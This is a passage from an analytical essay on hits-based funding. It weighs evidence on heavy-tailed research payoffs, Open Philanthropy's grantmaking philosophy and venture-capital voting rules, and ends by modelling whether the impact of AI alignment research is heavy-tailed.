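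The shape of the payoff distribution also depends on how a paper's value rises with its citations. Suppose a paper's value is its citation count raised to the power $k$. Its value exceeds $v$ when its citations exceed $v^{1/k}$, so a tail exponent of $a$ for citations becomes $a/k$ for value. Redner's exponent for citations is 2, so if value is proportional to citations, the exponent for value is also 2. If a paper with twice the citations is worth four times as much, then $k = 2$ and the exponent falls to 1, where the mean is infinite. If value rises only with the square root of citations, the exponent is 4 and the tail is quite thin. We cannot determine from citation data which conversion is right.

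Venture returns are easier to compare than research results, because a dollar from one startup is worth the same as a dollar from another. Return multiples also account for cost, unlike royalties and citation counts. If expensive projects produce more of the big successes, value per dollar will be less concentrated than value per project. Venture data therefore support expecting a few research results to matter most, but they don't justify applying a particular power-law exponent to research.

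### Differences between scientists

A funder usually has to choose people or projects before the results exist, so it matters how much of the inequality in those results it can predict. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using the publication records of physicists in the *Physical Review* journals. Most of their results concern 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

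Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. It more often appears early or in mid-career than late because that is when scientists publish most. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers and kept the publication dates, the timing of the most-cited papers looked the same. Citations per paper did not build up before a scientist's most-cited paper or stay higher afterwards.

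This might suggest that success is pure luck, so Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every physicist's papers draw their citations from the same distribution. In that model, scientists differ only in how many papers they write. It failed because physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have a better best paper, in a way that the model could not reproduce. Their second model gives each scientist a constant personal factor $Q$, which multiplies the luck $p$ of each paper:

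$$\text{citations} = Q \times p.$$

Both factors are lognormal. The median value of $p$ is about 2.5, so a typical paper by a scientist with a $Q$ of 10 gets about 25 citations, and one by a scientist with a $Q$ of 1.2 gets about three. After 100 papers, the first scientist can expect their most-cited paper to have about 250 citations, and the second can expect about 30. Writing another 100 papers would raise that expected maximum by more than 50 citations for the first scientist but only seven for the second.

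For a single paper, luck still matters much more than $Q$. The logarithm of $p$ has a variance of 0.93, while the logarithm of $Q$ has a variance of 0.21. Variances of independent factors add on a logarithmic scale, so luck accounts for 82% of the variation between papers. The two variances also show how much a funder could gain by choosing well:

| Choice | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with the most citations, known afterwards | 4.2 times the average | 10.4 times the average |
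| Papers by scientists with the highest $Q$ | 2.1 times the average | 3.1 times the average |

The first row shows ex post value, and the second shows ex ante value for a funder who knows each scientist's $Q$ exactly. Even that funder cannot predict most of the inequality between papers. Choosing the right people is still worthwhile, because doubling average citations is a large gain.

A funder has to estimate $Q$ from past papers. Sinatra and colleagues found that $Q$ was generally stable. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the estimates from the first and second halves of their output differed by no more than chance would produce. The researchers also used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict the later h-index, the largest number $h$ such that the scientist has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of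 the prediction for 71% of scientists, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model's error margins were right, so careers were less predictable than the model implied. Predicting the h-index is also easier than a funder's task, because the index includes citations to papers already published.

There are other reasons not to treat $Q$ as a measure of pure ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ could reflect a scientist's institution, field or education. Their sample also excludes people who left research early, for whom differences in $Q$ might be larger or harder to detect. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the results do not require differences in talent. It builds on a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. An updated version of that model could also produce the observed patterns.

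The assumption that $Q$ stays constant may also be too simple. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes that careers contain periods of unusually high impact that begin at random. A scientist's best paper can therefore still come at any time, but the second-best is more likely to be close to it. A funder that waited for a successful paper before offering support might fund part of a streak, which would be impossible if every paper's luck were independent.

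Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, compared these findings with evidence from other kinds of work. The share of the total held by the top 1% ranged from about 3% to over 80%:

| Measure | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in Y Combinator startups | over 80% |
| Income worldwide, 2005 | 21% |
| Career citations of established physicists | 7.2% |
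| Papers written by established physicists | 4.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
| The factor $Q$ among established physicists | 3.1% |
| Output in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

The figures for physicists cover only people with long careers, because they come from the fitted model of Sinatra and colleagues. Citations would be more concentrated among everyone who has ever written a paper. The table also shows that a "heavy-tailed" distribution can be about as concentrated at the top as a bell curve. The number of papers per physicist follows a lognormal and the output of cooks follows a bell curve, yet the top 1% have almost the same share in both. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* pointed out that a lognormal with a small variance is practically indistinguishable from a bell curve.

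Daniel and Todd still think that expected performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work whose results can spread widely, but the review made them slightly less confident. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), his summary for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd calls such differences important but often oversold. Another commenter objected that citations are a winner-takes-most market, in which a slightly better paper can receive most of the credit. If a funder backs the second-best scientist on a problem, the world may lose much less than the difference in citations suggests.

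Some evidence suggests that experts can at least recognise poor prospects. In a discussion of Daniel and Todd's review, a commenter cited a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. According to the commenter, 55% of the highest-rated inventions became commercial successes, compared with none of the lowest-rated. Many inventors went ahead despite bad ratings, which made the comparison possible. But success here was a yes-or-no outcome, so the figures don't show whether the raters could tell a modest success from a hit.

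### Funding rules and top papers

A funder can also influence the results of the people it has chosen. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supports individual researchers for long periods and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, gives grants with short review cycles and set deliverables, and may not renew a grant if the project fails.

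The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists who are already very successful, so simply comparing them with other scientists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used a control group of NIH-funded scientists with similar achievements and adjusted for the remaining differences in two steps. They first estimated each scientist's probability of receiving a Howard Hughes appointment, given their record, and used it to weight the two groups so that they resembled each other (propensity-score weighting). They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments (difference-in-differences), which removes any fixed gap between the groups, such as one group always publishing two more top papers a year.

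Azoulay and colleagues found that the Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the control group, but also had more flops. The scientists' research also moved in new directions, which suggests that they used their freedom to explore.

The flops help to show how the funding worked. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, a grant that raised every paper's citations by 25% would increase the share of papers reaching the old top 1% from 1% to 1.7%, and reduce the share in the old bottom 10% from 10% to about 7%. A grant that left the typical paper unchanged but widened the spread of log citations by a tenth would also increase the top share to 1.7%, but it would raise the bottom share to about 12%. More hits and more flops fit the second case better, as one would expect if scientists were taking more risks. The evidence is not conclusive, because scientists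 who simply publish more papers will also have more hits and more flops.

The comparison is also limited because weighting can balance only what the researchers observe. If the institute's selectors recognised promise that had not yet appeared in the publication record, their scientists would have outperformed the others under any funder. MaRS, a Canadian innovation centre, reports in its account of the study, *Shortage of game-changing innovators and projects, or wrong incentives?*, that Howard Hughes scientists also received more money. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of larger budgets, longer terms and a prestigious appointment. All the scientists also had strong records before the comparison began, so the same freedom might produce fewer hits, or only more flops, among researchers with weaker records or in a field where nobody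 can yet tell good work from bad.

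## Open Philanthropy's case for hits-based giving

Most foundations choose among people and ideas with much thinner records than the Howard Hughes scientists had. In *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), Holden Karnofsky, who was then leading Open Philanthropy, argued that they should still be willing to fail often. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence, such as those that supply bed nets against malaria. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell to advise the donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away billions of dollars. Karnofsky said in an interview, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that the two organisations had in some ways opposite philosophies.

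Holden Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the total impact and make up for many failures. If so, a foundation that avoids failure will also miss most of the good it could do.

### Two grants with the same expected value

Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The second grant would also prevent 500 deaths on average (0.1 × 5,000), so he considers the two equally promising.

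The example supports indifference to risk rather than a preference for it. A funder who accepts the reasoning will choose the risky grant only when its expected value is higher. The example doesn't depend on heavy tails, because the same arithmetic applies to any gamble. To conclude that a foundation should expect to fail often, Karnofsky also needs evidence that the best available grants tend to be risky.

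The two grants are also equal only if the 10% estimate is right. If the true chance is 5%, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, at $4,000 each. At 20%, it prevents 1,000, at $1,000 each. It is hard to tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance when no two projects are alike, and people who are excited about a project will tend to guess high. Karnofsky made a similar point about politics in EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*. If bed nets and a controversial political cause seem to help people equally, he said, the bed nets are probably better, because donors are biased toward what they want to believe. The same caution seems appropriate for speculative research, so a risky grant should look clearly better than a safe one before a funder chooses it.

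Open Philanthropy seldom calculated expected values explicitly. Karnofsky told EA Global that staff looked for causes that were important, neglected by other funders and tractable (money could achieve something), because grants to such causes tend to do more good per dollar. Staff also compared grants with the "last dollar", the least valuable spending that the foundation would otherwise do. For work on humanity's long-term future, they estimated that this spending would prevent one extinction for every $245 trillion, a figure Karnofsky called "just a guess".

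### Why the best grants might be risky

Karnofsky's first reason is historical. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists to breed better crops for poor countries. Many people believe this work set off the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that Wikipedia, his source, credits with saving over a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s the women's rights activist Katharine McCormick paid for the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which Wiblin and Harris say could not have gone ahead without her cheque for $40,000. Karnofsky also cites conservative donors in the United States who, according to Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, backed long-term projects whose success they could not predict and eventually changed the legal profession. He adds that these examples illustrate how large the effects were, not whether they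 were good.

One success on this scale can make up for many failures. If philanthropy deserves credit for only one in a thousand of the billion lives, that is still a million lives. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that, by GiveWell's estimate, a few thousand dollars can prevent an infant's death. At $4,000 each, saving a million lives would cost $4 billion. A foundation could therefore have spent $4 billion in today's money on the crop research and similar projects that failed, and still have done as well as GiveWell's charities.

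The history doesn't show how much foundations spent on such failures. Karnofsky began his search with a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, which excluded failures by design. He admitted to Wiblin and Harris that the cases were "cherry-picked", and said that Open Philanthropy was paying historians to check whether philanthropy had really been so effective in them. Those checks could correct exaggerated success stories but couldn't establish a failure rate. In writing, Karnofsky claimed more modestly that in "at least a few cases" a donor took a major risk and had enough impact to potentially make up for many failures.

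The value of these donations also depends on what would have happened without them. Wiblin and Harris write that the breakthroughs "only happened when they did" because of their donors, which leaves open whether they would have happened later anyway. If someone else would have paid for the pill ten years later, McCormick's contribution was ten years of earlier access, which is a large benefit for $40,000 but far less than the whole value of the pill.

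History shows that philanthropy can produce enormous hits, but not how often a foundation should expect one or how to find it. Karnofsky says he knows too little about the donors behind past hits to say much about their methods with confidence.

His second reason is comparative advantage. Governments and investors usually have more money than foundations, but investors need a profit and governments must justify their spending to a wide audience. A foundation can back an unproven idea, wait decades for results, or support work whose importance only specialists can see. Azoulay and colleagues' results for the Howard Hughes scientists fit this argument. But freedom to take risks helps only if more cautious funders have left good risky projects unfunded.

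AI safety may now have fewer projects that other funders neglect. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that governments and corporations had no incentive to worry about unlikely but extreme outcomes, but both now fund alignment research. He advises hesitating over any grant that would suit another funder, because the foundation will either be funding the work only a little sooner than the other funder would have or backing something the other funder turned down for good reasons. On that advice, a philanthropist should look mainly at work that companies and governments have little reason to support.

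### The likeness to venture capital

Karnofsky's third reason is that many kinds of investing are already hits businesses, and he cites Graham's essay on Y Combinator. A foundation, like a venture fund, divides a fixed sum among projects whose outcomes vary widely. He thinks hits-based methods probably suit foundations even better, because foundations don't need a profit and can wait longer.

But competition among investors can push up the price of a startup's shares. Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of becoming worth $500 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $50 million, so someone who buys shares at a $10 million valuation can expect five times their money back. If rival investors notice the same opportunity and bid the valuation up to $50 million, a buyer can expect only to break even. Investors therefore do best by backing good ideas that others overlook.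 They also pay less for ideas that others dislike, which partly compensates them if the others turn out to be right.

A grant has no such price. A year of a researcher's time costs about the same however many funders want to pay for it, but competition reduces the grant's counterfactual value. If there were an 80% chance that another funder would make the grant that prevents 500 deaths, making it would prevent only 100 additional deaths on average, plus whatever good the other funder could do with the money it saved. A good project has more counterfactual value if it is unpopular, but funders get no discount on unpopular projects that turn out to be bad. The success of contrarian investors is therefore weak evidence that contrarian grantmaking will succeed.

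A venture firm whose funds keep losing money will struggle to raise a new one, but a foundation with one committed donor can keep making bad grants for as long as the donor believes in it.

### Rules that might exclude hits

Karnofsky tests a foundation's rules by asking whether they are compatible with the best grants imaginable. He thinks that a rule which systematically discourages the biggest hits is probably wrong for hits-based giving, even if it works well elsewhere. On this basis he rejects several common rules, while keeping part of what they are meant to protect:

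| Common rule | Karnofsky's objection | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Require strong evidence first | Good evidence takes sustained, well-funded work, so ideas that have it are rarely neglected | Serious study of the case for and against |
| Seek a high chance of success | Justifying a high chance usually takes strong evidence | Successes large enough to cover the failures |
| Defer to experts | Early work that changes expert opinion could itself be a hit | At least some experts should agree |
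| Avoid controversy | Neglected causes often face hostile norms or organised opponents | Honesty and ordinary ethics |
| Justify every grant fully in writing | Staff would avoid good grants that are hard to explain | Publishing the main pros, cons and premises |
| Strictly avoid conflicts of interest | Staff are often friends with the best-informed people in a field | Disclosure and a search for opposing views |

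He illustrates the point about controversy with the pill. He argues that governments and other funders neglected contraception research because it was so controversial, which left room for a single donor to make a great difference. His example for the point about public justification is Open Philanthropy's work on how the Federal Reserve balances inflation against unemployment. The subject takes years to understand, which he believes is partly why other funders neglect it. To keep staff from avoiding such grants, the foundation had them argue for a grant in an internal document. Other employees wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

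Karnofsky's test for rules is too strict, however, because a rule that excludes some hits may exclude an even larger share of the failures. Suppose a foundation can fund 100 of 1,000 applications, 20 of which would become hits. Choosing at random would give it two hits on average. If it considers only projects that several experts support, and this removes half of the hits and nine tenths of the failures, 10 hits remain among 108 projects. Funding 100 of those at random would give it about nine hits, more than four times as many as without the rule.

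Heavy tails can reverse this result if experts tend to reject the largest hits. In the example, the rule does harm only if the ten excluded hits hold more than about 89% of the value of all twenty. That is possible when a single hit is worth far more than the rest, but a foundation would need some evidence of this before abandoning the rule. A foundation whose own judgement is much better than chance also has less to gain from the experts. A rule's usefulness therefore depends on what it excludes in practice, and one famous success that it would have blocked isn't enough evidence against it.

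### Deep knowledge and trusted people

Instead of these rules, Karnofsky wants a foundation to learn a field thoroughly or find a trusted person who has. He warns that a funder with only a superficial understanding will either duplicate others' work or pick up projects that better-informed funders rejected. He wants as few people as possible to set strategy and make decisions, because a compromise among people with very different views is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary. He would rather the foundation support strong leaders with few or no conditions than pay unremarkable people to carry out its plans.

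He also recommends estimating how much good a project would do in the best plausible case and how much damage it could do in the worst. The best case is a proxy for importance, because a precise expected value is rarely available. The worst case helps a foundation decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for counterarguments.

Karnofsky's ideal grant begins with a staff member who knows a field deeply and is very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate. The idea may sound strange or unattractive to him at first, but when he asks how it could fail, he finds that the staff member has already thought carefully about his questions.

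Research on venture capital gives some support to this trust in individuals. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?*, tracked individual investors as they moved between firms. They estimated that partners' skills mattered two to five times as much as the organisation in explaining performance. If grantmakers differ as much, hiring good ones matters more than designing good procedures. But venture firms can eventually identify skilled partners from their exits, whereas a foundation often gets little feedback on the results of its research grants.

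The advice to back strong leaders seems less well supported. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 deals that one early-stage venture firm had considered. The quality of a startup's team predicted whether it got its initial funding, but its market and product were better predictors of large later financings and long-term success. Jang and Kaplan note that other recent studies also found that venture capitalists give too much weight to the team when they first invest. Grantmakers who look for impressive people may make the same mistake, and a grant with no conditions would leave them few ways to correct it.

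### Telling good risks from bad ones

A foundation that expects most of its grants to fail can explain away almost any run of failures. Skilled and unskilled risk-takers would both mostly fail, possibly for years. Karnofsky addresses this problem by asking how a "hits-based mentality" differs from arrogance. In his view, arrogant funders are certain that they are right and jump to conclusions from limited information. At their worst, they deceive or coerce people because they think their cause justifies it. He thinks good hits-based funders admit doubt, study the case against their ideas and follow ordinary ethics.

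The answer is useful because outsiders can look for these signs before any results arrive. The signs are better for detecting recklessness than poor judgement, because a funder could be modest, well read and honest and still choose projects badly.

A funder's results can expose poor judgement if there are enough of them. Suppose that each grant by a skilled funder has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, and each grant by an unskilled funder has a 1% chance. Ten failures in a row would happen to the skilled funder 35% of the time and to the unskilled one 90% of the time, so such a run would be weak evidence of poor judgement. Thirty in a row would happen to them 4% and 74% of the time, respectively. An observer who initially thought the funder equally likely to be skilled or unskilled should then be about 95% sure that the funder is unskilled. If the chances of a hit were 1% and 0.1%, it would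 take about 300 failures to be as sure. The claim to be taking good risks is therefore testable in principle, provided that someone can recognise a hit when it happens.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to answer that question. He thought the approach could well be effective, but described it as one in which 90% of grants have no impact. Karnofsky had said only that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failing, if the expected value was high enough. A foundation could follow that policy and still make many grants with a good chance of modest success, so a researcher counting its hits would have to compare them with the odds of success it gave each grant at the time.

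Counting hits and failures would test much of Open Philanthropy's work, since a talk it published (Open Philanthropy, 2017) described hits-based giving as a consistent theme of everything it did. At EA Global in 2018, Karnofsky cited "tangible wins" in farm animal welfare and similar signs in criminal justice reform, and said he wanted "more of a track record". He did not say how many grants had become hits or how many had failed. In both fields a grant can produce visible results within a few years, for example when a fast-food company changes its standards for the treatment of chickens. Early wins there are therefore only weak evidence that the foundation can choose long-term research well.

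Forecasts can provide an earlier check. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that staff who proposed a grant had to make predictions with numerical probabilities and set out their reservations and the best case against the grant. If staff give 100 outcomes a 10% chance each, about ten should happen. If the forecasts were sound and the outcomes independent, two or fewer would happen only about once in 500 times, so such a result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Staff can predict events in the next year or two, such as whether a team completes an experiment. Accurate forecasts would show that staff understand their grantees, but not that the completed experiments will matter.

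A foundation could also follow up the applicants it rejected, much as Jang and Kaplan did with startups. They found that the deals a venture firm had examined more thoroughly did better later, which they take as evidence of real but noisy selection ability. Of the startups the firm funded, 32% later raised over $10 million and 13% over $25 million. With grants, a gap between funded and rejected applicants would be ambiguous, because the money itself helps people succeed. Finding no gap would be more informative, because it would suggest that neither the selection nor the money had made much difference.

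### Friends and insiders

Karnofsky is frank about his conflicts of interest. In 2016 he lived with friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of his staff had close ties to it. Specialists hired for a particular cause were often friends with the people best suited to advise the foundation or receive its grants. He concedes that these relationships greatly increase the risk of biased decisions.

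He defends the ties by arguing that if a few projects account for most of a foundation's impact, and some of the best ideas come from friends, then the foundation could lose a large part of its expected value by refusing to hear those ideas. As safeguards, he asks staff to tell decision-makers about their relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and understand the main issues themselves where they can. He also asks them to consider how a relationship may be distorting their view, and to consult colleagues who have no conflict of interest.

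By the same argument, a foundation can lose a lot by looking mainly among friends. In a power law with tail exponent $a$, the largest of $n$ cases is typically proportional to $n^{1/a}$. If the pool of projects is ten times larger, its best project is about six times as valuable when $a$ is 1.3, and about three times as valuable when $a$ is 2. With a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the gain would usually be small. When tails are heavy, a foundation that ignores either friends or strangers may therefore miss the most valuable projects, and there are far more strangers. But it can benefit from the larger pool only if it can recognise good projects by people it doesn't know, and the difficulty of doing so is the strongest argument for relying on existing relationships.

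Karnofsky also treats the choice as starker than it is. He says that asking his friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking support would exclude some of the people whose opinions he values most. A foundation could let friends submit ideas and give advice but leave the decision to someone with no tie to them. His safeguards call for such a person's input but don't give that person the final say.

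Written criteria could also help. A foundation can write down what it values in a particular field before it reads any applications, score each application against those criteria, and let staff override the score if they explain why. Strange but promising projects could still be funded, and favouritism would be harder to overlook. Applicants might learn to write for the scores, so staff would still need to be able to override them.

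Outsiders may hesitate to point out such problems. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris of a saying that people who become philanthropists never tell a bad joke again, because everyone laughs at all their jokes. He said this could be "a very toxic environment", in which he might keep making a mistake because nobody wanted to criticise him.

By 2018 the foundation's reluctance to be an organisation's main funder gave it one check that depended less on its own staff. Karnofsky told EA Global that it was very hesitant to provide more than half of an organisation's budget unless it felt able to be the only body holding that organisation to account. Most of the groups working on global catastrophic risks or building the effective altruism community therefore needed other donors. This helps most when those donors reach their own conclusions, because support from donors who belong to the same circle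 and rely on the same advisers adds little information.

### One champion or a committee

Some venture firms use a rule similar to Karnofsky's preference for few decision-makers. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest venture investors in the United States, of which 35 responded. For seed investments, 60% of the firms let a single partner approve a deal whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone vetoed it. In practice an enthusiastic champion was enough at 90% of the firms, which suggests that partners seldom used the veto. For later-stage deals, the same firms mostly required majority or unanimous support. *Catching outliers*, a later version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, adds that firms said they used the champion rule to "catch outliers".

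A mathematical model in the 2020 paper explains why this could be sensible. A project's value is the sum of $M$ independent characteristics, such as the quality of its technology, its market and its managers:

$$V = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_M.$$

Each partner can judge only one characteristic, and the firm invests if at least $k$ partners vote in favour. Under the champion rule $k$ is 1, and under unanimity it equals the number of partners. Each partner considers the case in which their own vote decides the outcome. Under the champion rule, a yes vote is decisive only when everyone else has voted no, so the partner needs to have seen something exceptional. Under unanimity, it is decisive only when everyone else has voted yes, so a mildly favourable impression may be enough.

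Suppose a startup costs 10 to fund and has five characteristics, one for each of five partners. One startup scores 40 on technology and −5 on everything else, and another scores 4 on all five. Both are worth 20, twice their cost. The champion rule will accept the uneven startup and probably reject the balanced one, while a majority vote will probably do the opposite. If the characteristics have heavy-tailed distributions, the biggest winners will nearly always be uneven, because an extreme total is more likely to come from one enormous value than from several large ones. This holds for both lognormal distributions and power laws, so it doesn't depend on which of the two describes venture returns.

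Malenko and colleagues estimated the champion rule's advantage in a numerical example with 20 characteristics, a tail exponent of 1.7 and five partners. In a fund with 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return was 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. They caution that the example exaggerates the difference because it treats the partners' judgements as independent. Neither these modelled percentages nor the survey of firms' practices is direct evidence that champions have earned higher returns.

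Some data on returns do support the model's explanation for changing the voting rule at later stages. Among 8,603 financing rounds with known outcomes, at least three quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, but the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested. The top 1% of rounds from Series C onwards returned at least about 20 times the money invested. Majority voting should therefore cost a firm less at later stages, because there are fewer extreme winners to miss.

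In the model, the champion rule works better with more partners who can each approve an investment, because a champion can spot an extreme winner only if a partner is able to judge its outstanding characteristic. With 20 characteristics, the chance of that is one in four for five partners and one in 20 for a single decision-maker. The investment committees in the survey had 10.4 partners on average. Karnofsky's aim of leaving each cause largely to its best-informed person makes sense if that person understands far more of a project than one venture partner would. Otherwise, a foundation would find more outliers by letting several people with different expertise each approve grants.

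Open Philanthropy's formal procedure in 2016 was stricter than a champion rule, because Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve a staff member's proposal. Karnofsky intended to scrutinise proposals less as he came to trust the staff. He left in April 2024, according to an editor's note on *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016), so the procedure may have changed.

The champion rule also works well only when partners share the same goal. Malenko and colleagues extended the model to partners who give extra weight to the characteristic they judge themselves, perhaps because approval would help their careers. When that bias is strong enough, champions push through too many pet projects, and a rule that requires more votes does better. A program officer who wants to fund a friend has a similar bias, so Karnofsky's tolerance for conflicts of interest weakens his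 case for having few decision-makers. A foundation that lets one person approve grants has more reason to be strict about that person's relationships with applicants.

If projects have a heavy tail of losses instead of gains, the best rule for avoiding the worst outcomes is unanimity, because one partner who sees a fatal flaw can then stop the project. A research grant, unlike a venture stake, can turn out worse than a total loss because it may do harm. A foundation that faces heavy tails of both gains and losses could let one champion approve a grant unless a colleague objects that it might do serious damage. Colleagues could base such a veto on Karnofsky's question about the worst plausible case, but they could not block a project merely because they expect it to fail.

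## Is the impact of alignment research heavy-tailed?

A foundation that accepts many failures in alignment research is betting that a few projects can be worth far more than the rest. Patents, new drugs and scientific papers all have skewed payoffs, but alignment research aims to reduce the chance that advanced AI systems will do serious damage, which is harder to measure. Nobody can observe that chance, and the few attempts to value safety grants rely on judgement. The case for heavy tails therefore depends mostly on reasoning about how alignment research produces value.

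### When factors multiply

A new safety technique does little good unless it addresses an important problem, works as claimed, is ready in time for the systems that need it and is adopted by their developers. For example, a correct solution that no developer uses makes no AI system safer. The value of a result is therefore closer to the product of these factors than to their sum, which suggests a lognormal distribution.

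In a simple model, the value of a research result is the product of five scores, for importance, correctness, adoption, timing, and the size of the improvement over existing methods. Each score is 1, 2 or 4 with equal odds. The 243 equally likely combinations have values from 1 to 1,024, although each score varies only fourfold. The median value is 32 and the mean is $(7/3)^5$, or about 69. Almost four fifths of results fall below the mean. Fewer than 9% are worth 256 or more, but they account for 44% of the total value.

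The top 1% of results in this example account for only about 10% of the value, which is similar to the concentration of citations within a scientific field and far below that of patent values. But this share depends heavily on the scores, and would be 35% if each factor were 1, 4 or 16 instead. Multiplication is a good reason to expect skewed results, but a funder can't use it to estimate how skewed they are because nobody knows how widely the real factors vary.

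The factors may not be independent either. If the most important problems are also the hardest to solve, high scores for importance will tend to come with low scores for correctness, and the products will vary less. The products will vary more if some teams are good at everything. In the extreme case, all five scores are always equal, so the product is 1, 32 or 1,024 with equal odds, and the mean rises from 69 to 352.

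Adoption is probably the factor that varies most. A few companies train most of the leading AI models, and once one of them publishes a method, the others can copy it easily. A single technique can therefore spread to nearly every large model, while most papers never affect any. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second would rate highly. RLHF began as the project of a few researchers and became a standard step in building chatbots.

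### When the weakest part decides

The five factors above describe one project, but the safety of an AI system depends on many projects. A developer needs training methods that give a model the right aims, tests that detect dangerous behaviour, and security that stops thieves from copying the model. If the system is only as safe as its weakest part, its score is the lowest of its parts' scores. With five parts scored the same way as the five factors, the system's score would range from 1 to 4, with a mean of 1.14. In 87% of cases, at least one part would score 1, so the system would too.

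The way the scores combine matters more than the scores themselves:

| How five scores of 1, 2 or 4 combine | Lowest | Highest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 1 | 1,024 | 32 | 69 |
| Add them | 5 | 20 | 12 | 11.7 |
| Take the weakest | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Take the strongest | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.73 |

The last row applies when safeguards overlap, so that one good safeguard can make up for several poor ones. Real systems probably contain both arrangements. A harmful answer has to get past both the model's training and any filter on its output, so those two overlap. But a thief who copies the model can retrain it and remove the filter, so poor security can undo both.

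If a system is only as safe as its weakest part, most improvements achieve nothing by themselves. Suppose a project raises one part's score from 1 to 4. This helps only when the other four parts all score above 1, which happens about 20% of the time, and on average it raises the system's safety from 1 to 1.22. If the scores multiplied instead, the same project would always quadruple the total.

Projects can still differ greatly in value if a system is only as safe as its weakest part. When four parts score 4 and the fifth scores 1, fixing the fifth raises the system's safety from 1 to 4, while more work on the others adds nothing. A funder who accepts this model should still expect a few projects to matter most, but should look for them among neglected problems rather than the most impressive ideas. The funder should also be wary of giving the last project all the credit, since it would have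 achieved nothing without the earlier work on the other four parts.

### Rediscovery and a limited total

Important discoveries tend to attract several teams, which reduces the counterfactual value of being first. Suppose one method would do 1,000 units of good a year, but another team would find it six months later, so its discoverer adds 500 units. A second method would do only 50 units a year, but nobody else would find it for ten years, so its discoverer also adds 500. The two discoveries have the same counterfactual value, even though the first method does 20 times as much good a year.

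Rediscovery matters less when there is a deadline. If developers need a method before they release a dangerous system, having it six months earlier could be worth almost as much as having it at all. Timing can therefore offset part of the effect of rediscovery and make impact more heavy-tailed, but only for work that arrives just before its deadline.

The total value available is also finite. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, no project can lower it by more than ten percentage points. This rules out an infinite mean, but projects can still differ greatly in impact. One that lowers the chance by one point is worth a thousand times as much as one that lowers it by a thousandth of a point.

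The limit also makes the benefits of hits overlap. If two methods would each halve a 10% risk, the first to arrive removes five percentage points and the second removes two and a half. A venture fund with two enormous winners collects the full return on both, but a safety funder with two may have paid twice for part of the same benefit.

### Tomasik's doubts about large differences

Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, gives further reasons for doubt in his 2014 essay *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*. Responding to claims that some charities do thousands of times as much good per dollar as others, he suspects that many differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and that charities in the same field differ by less than about five times.

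These figures refer to ex ante value, which Tomasik defines as the estimate someone would reach after studying a charity for many years. He also counts only the effect of an extra donation. He thinks some academics have hundreds of times as much influence on their field as others, but that the best ones seldom have trouble finding money, so an extra dollar to them is worth much less than their talent suggests.

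Tomasik's main argument is that charities have many side effects, which add to the main effect instead of multiplying it. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main goal and charity B scores 1. On three other measures, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good as B, not 1,000 times. Likewise, writing an alignment paper that no developer uses may still train a young researcher or show others that an approach doesn't work. If most projects have side effects of this kind, the gap between the best and the worst is smaller than their main results suggest.

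He also thinks people overrate their own new ideas. Easy ideas are more common than hard ones, so a new idea is probably an easy one that someone else would soon have had.

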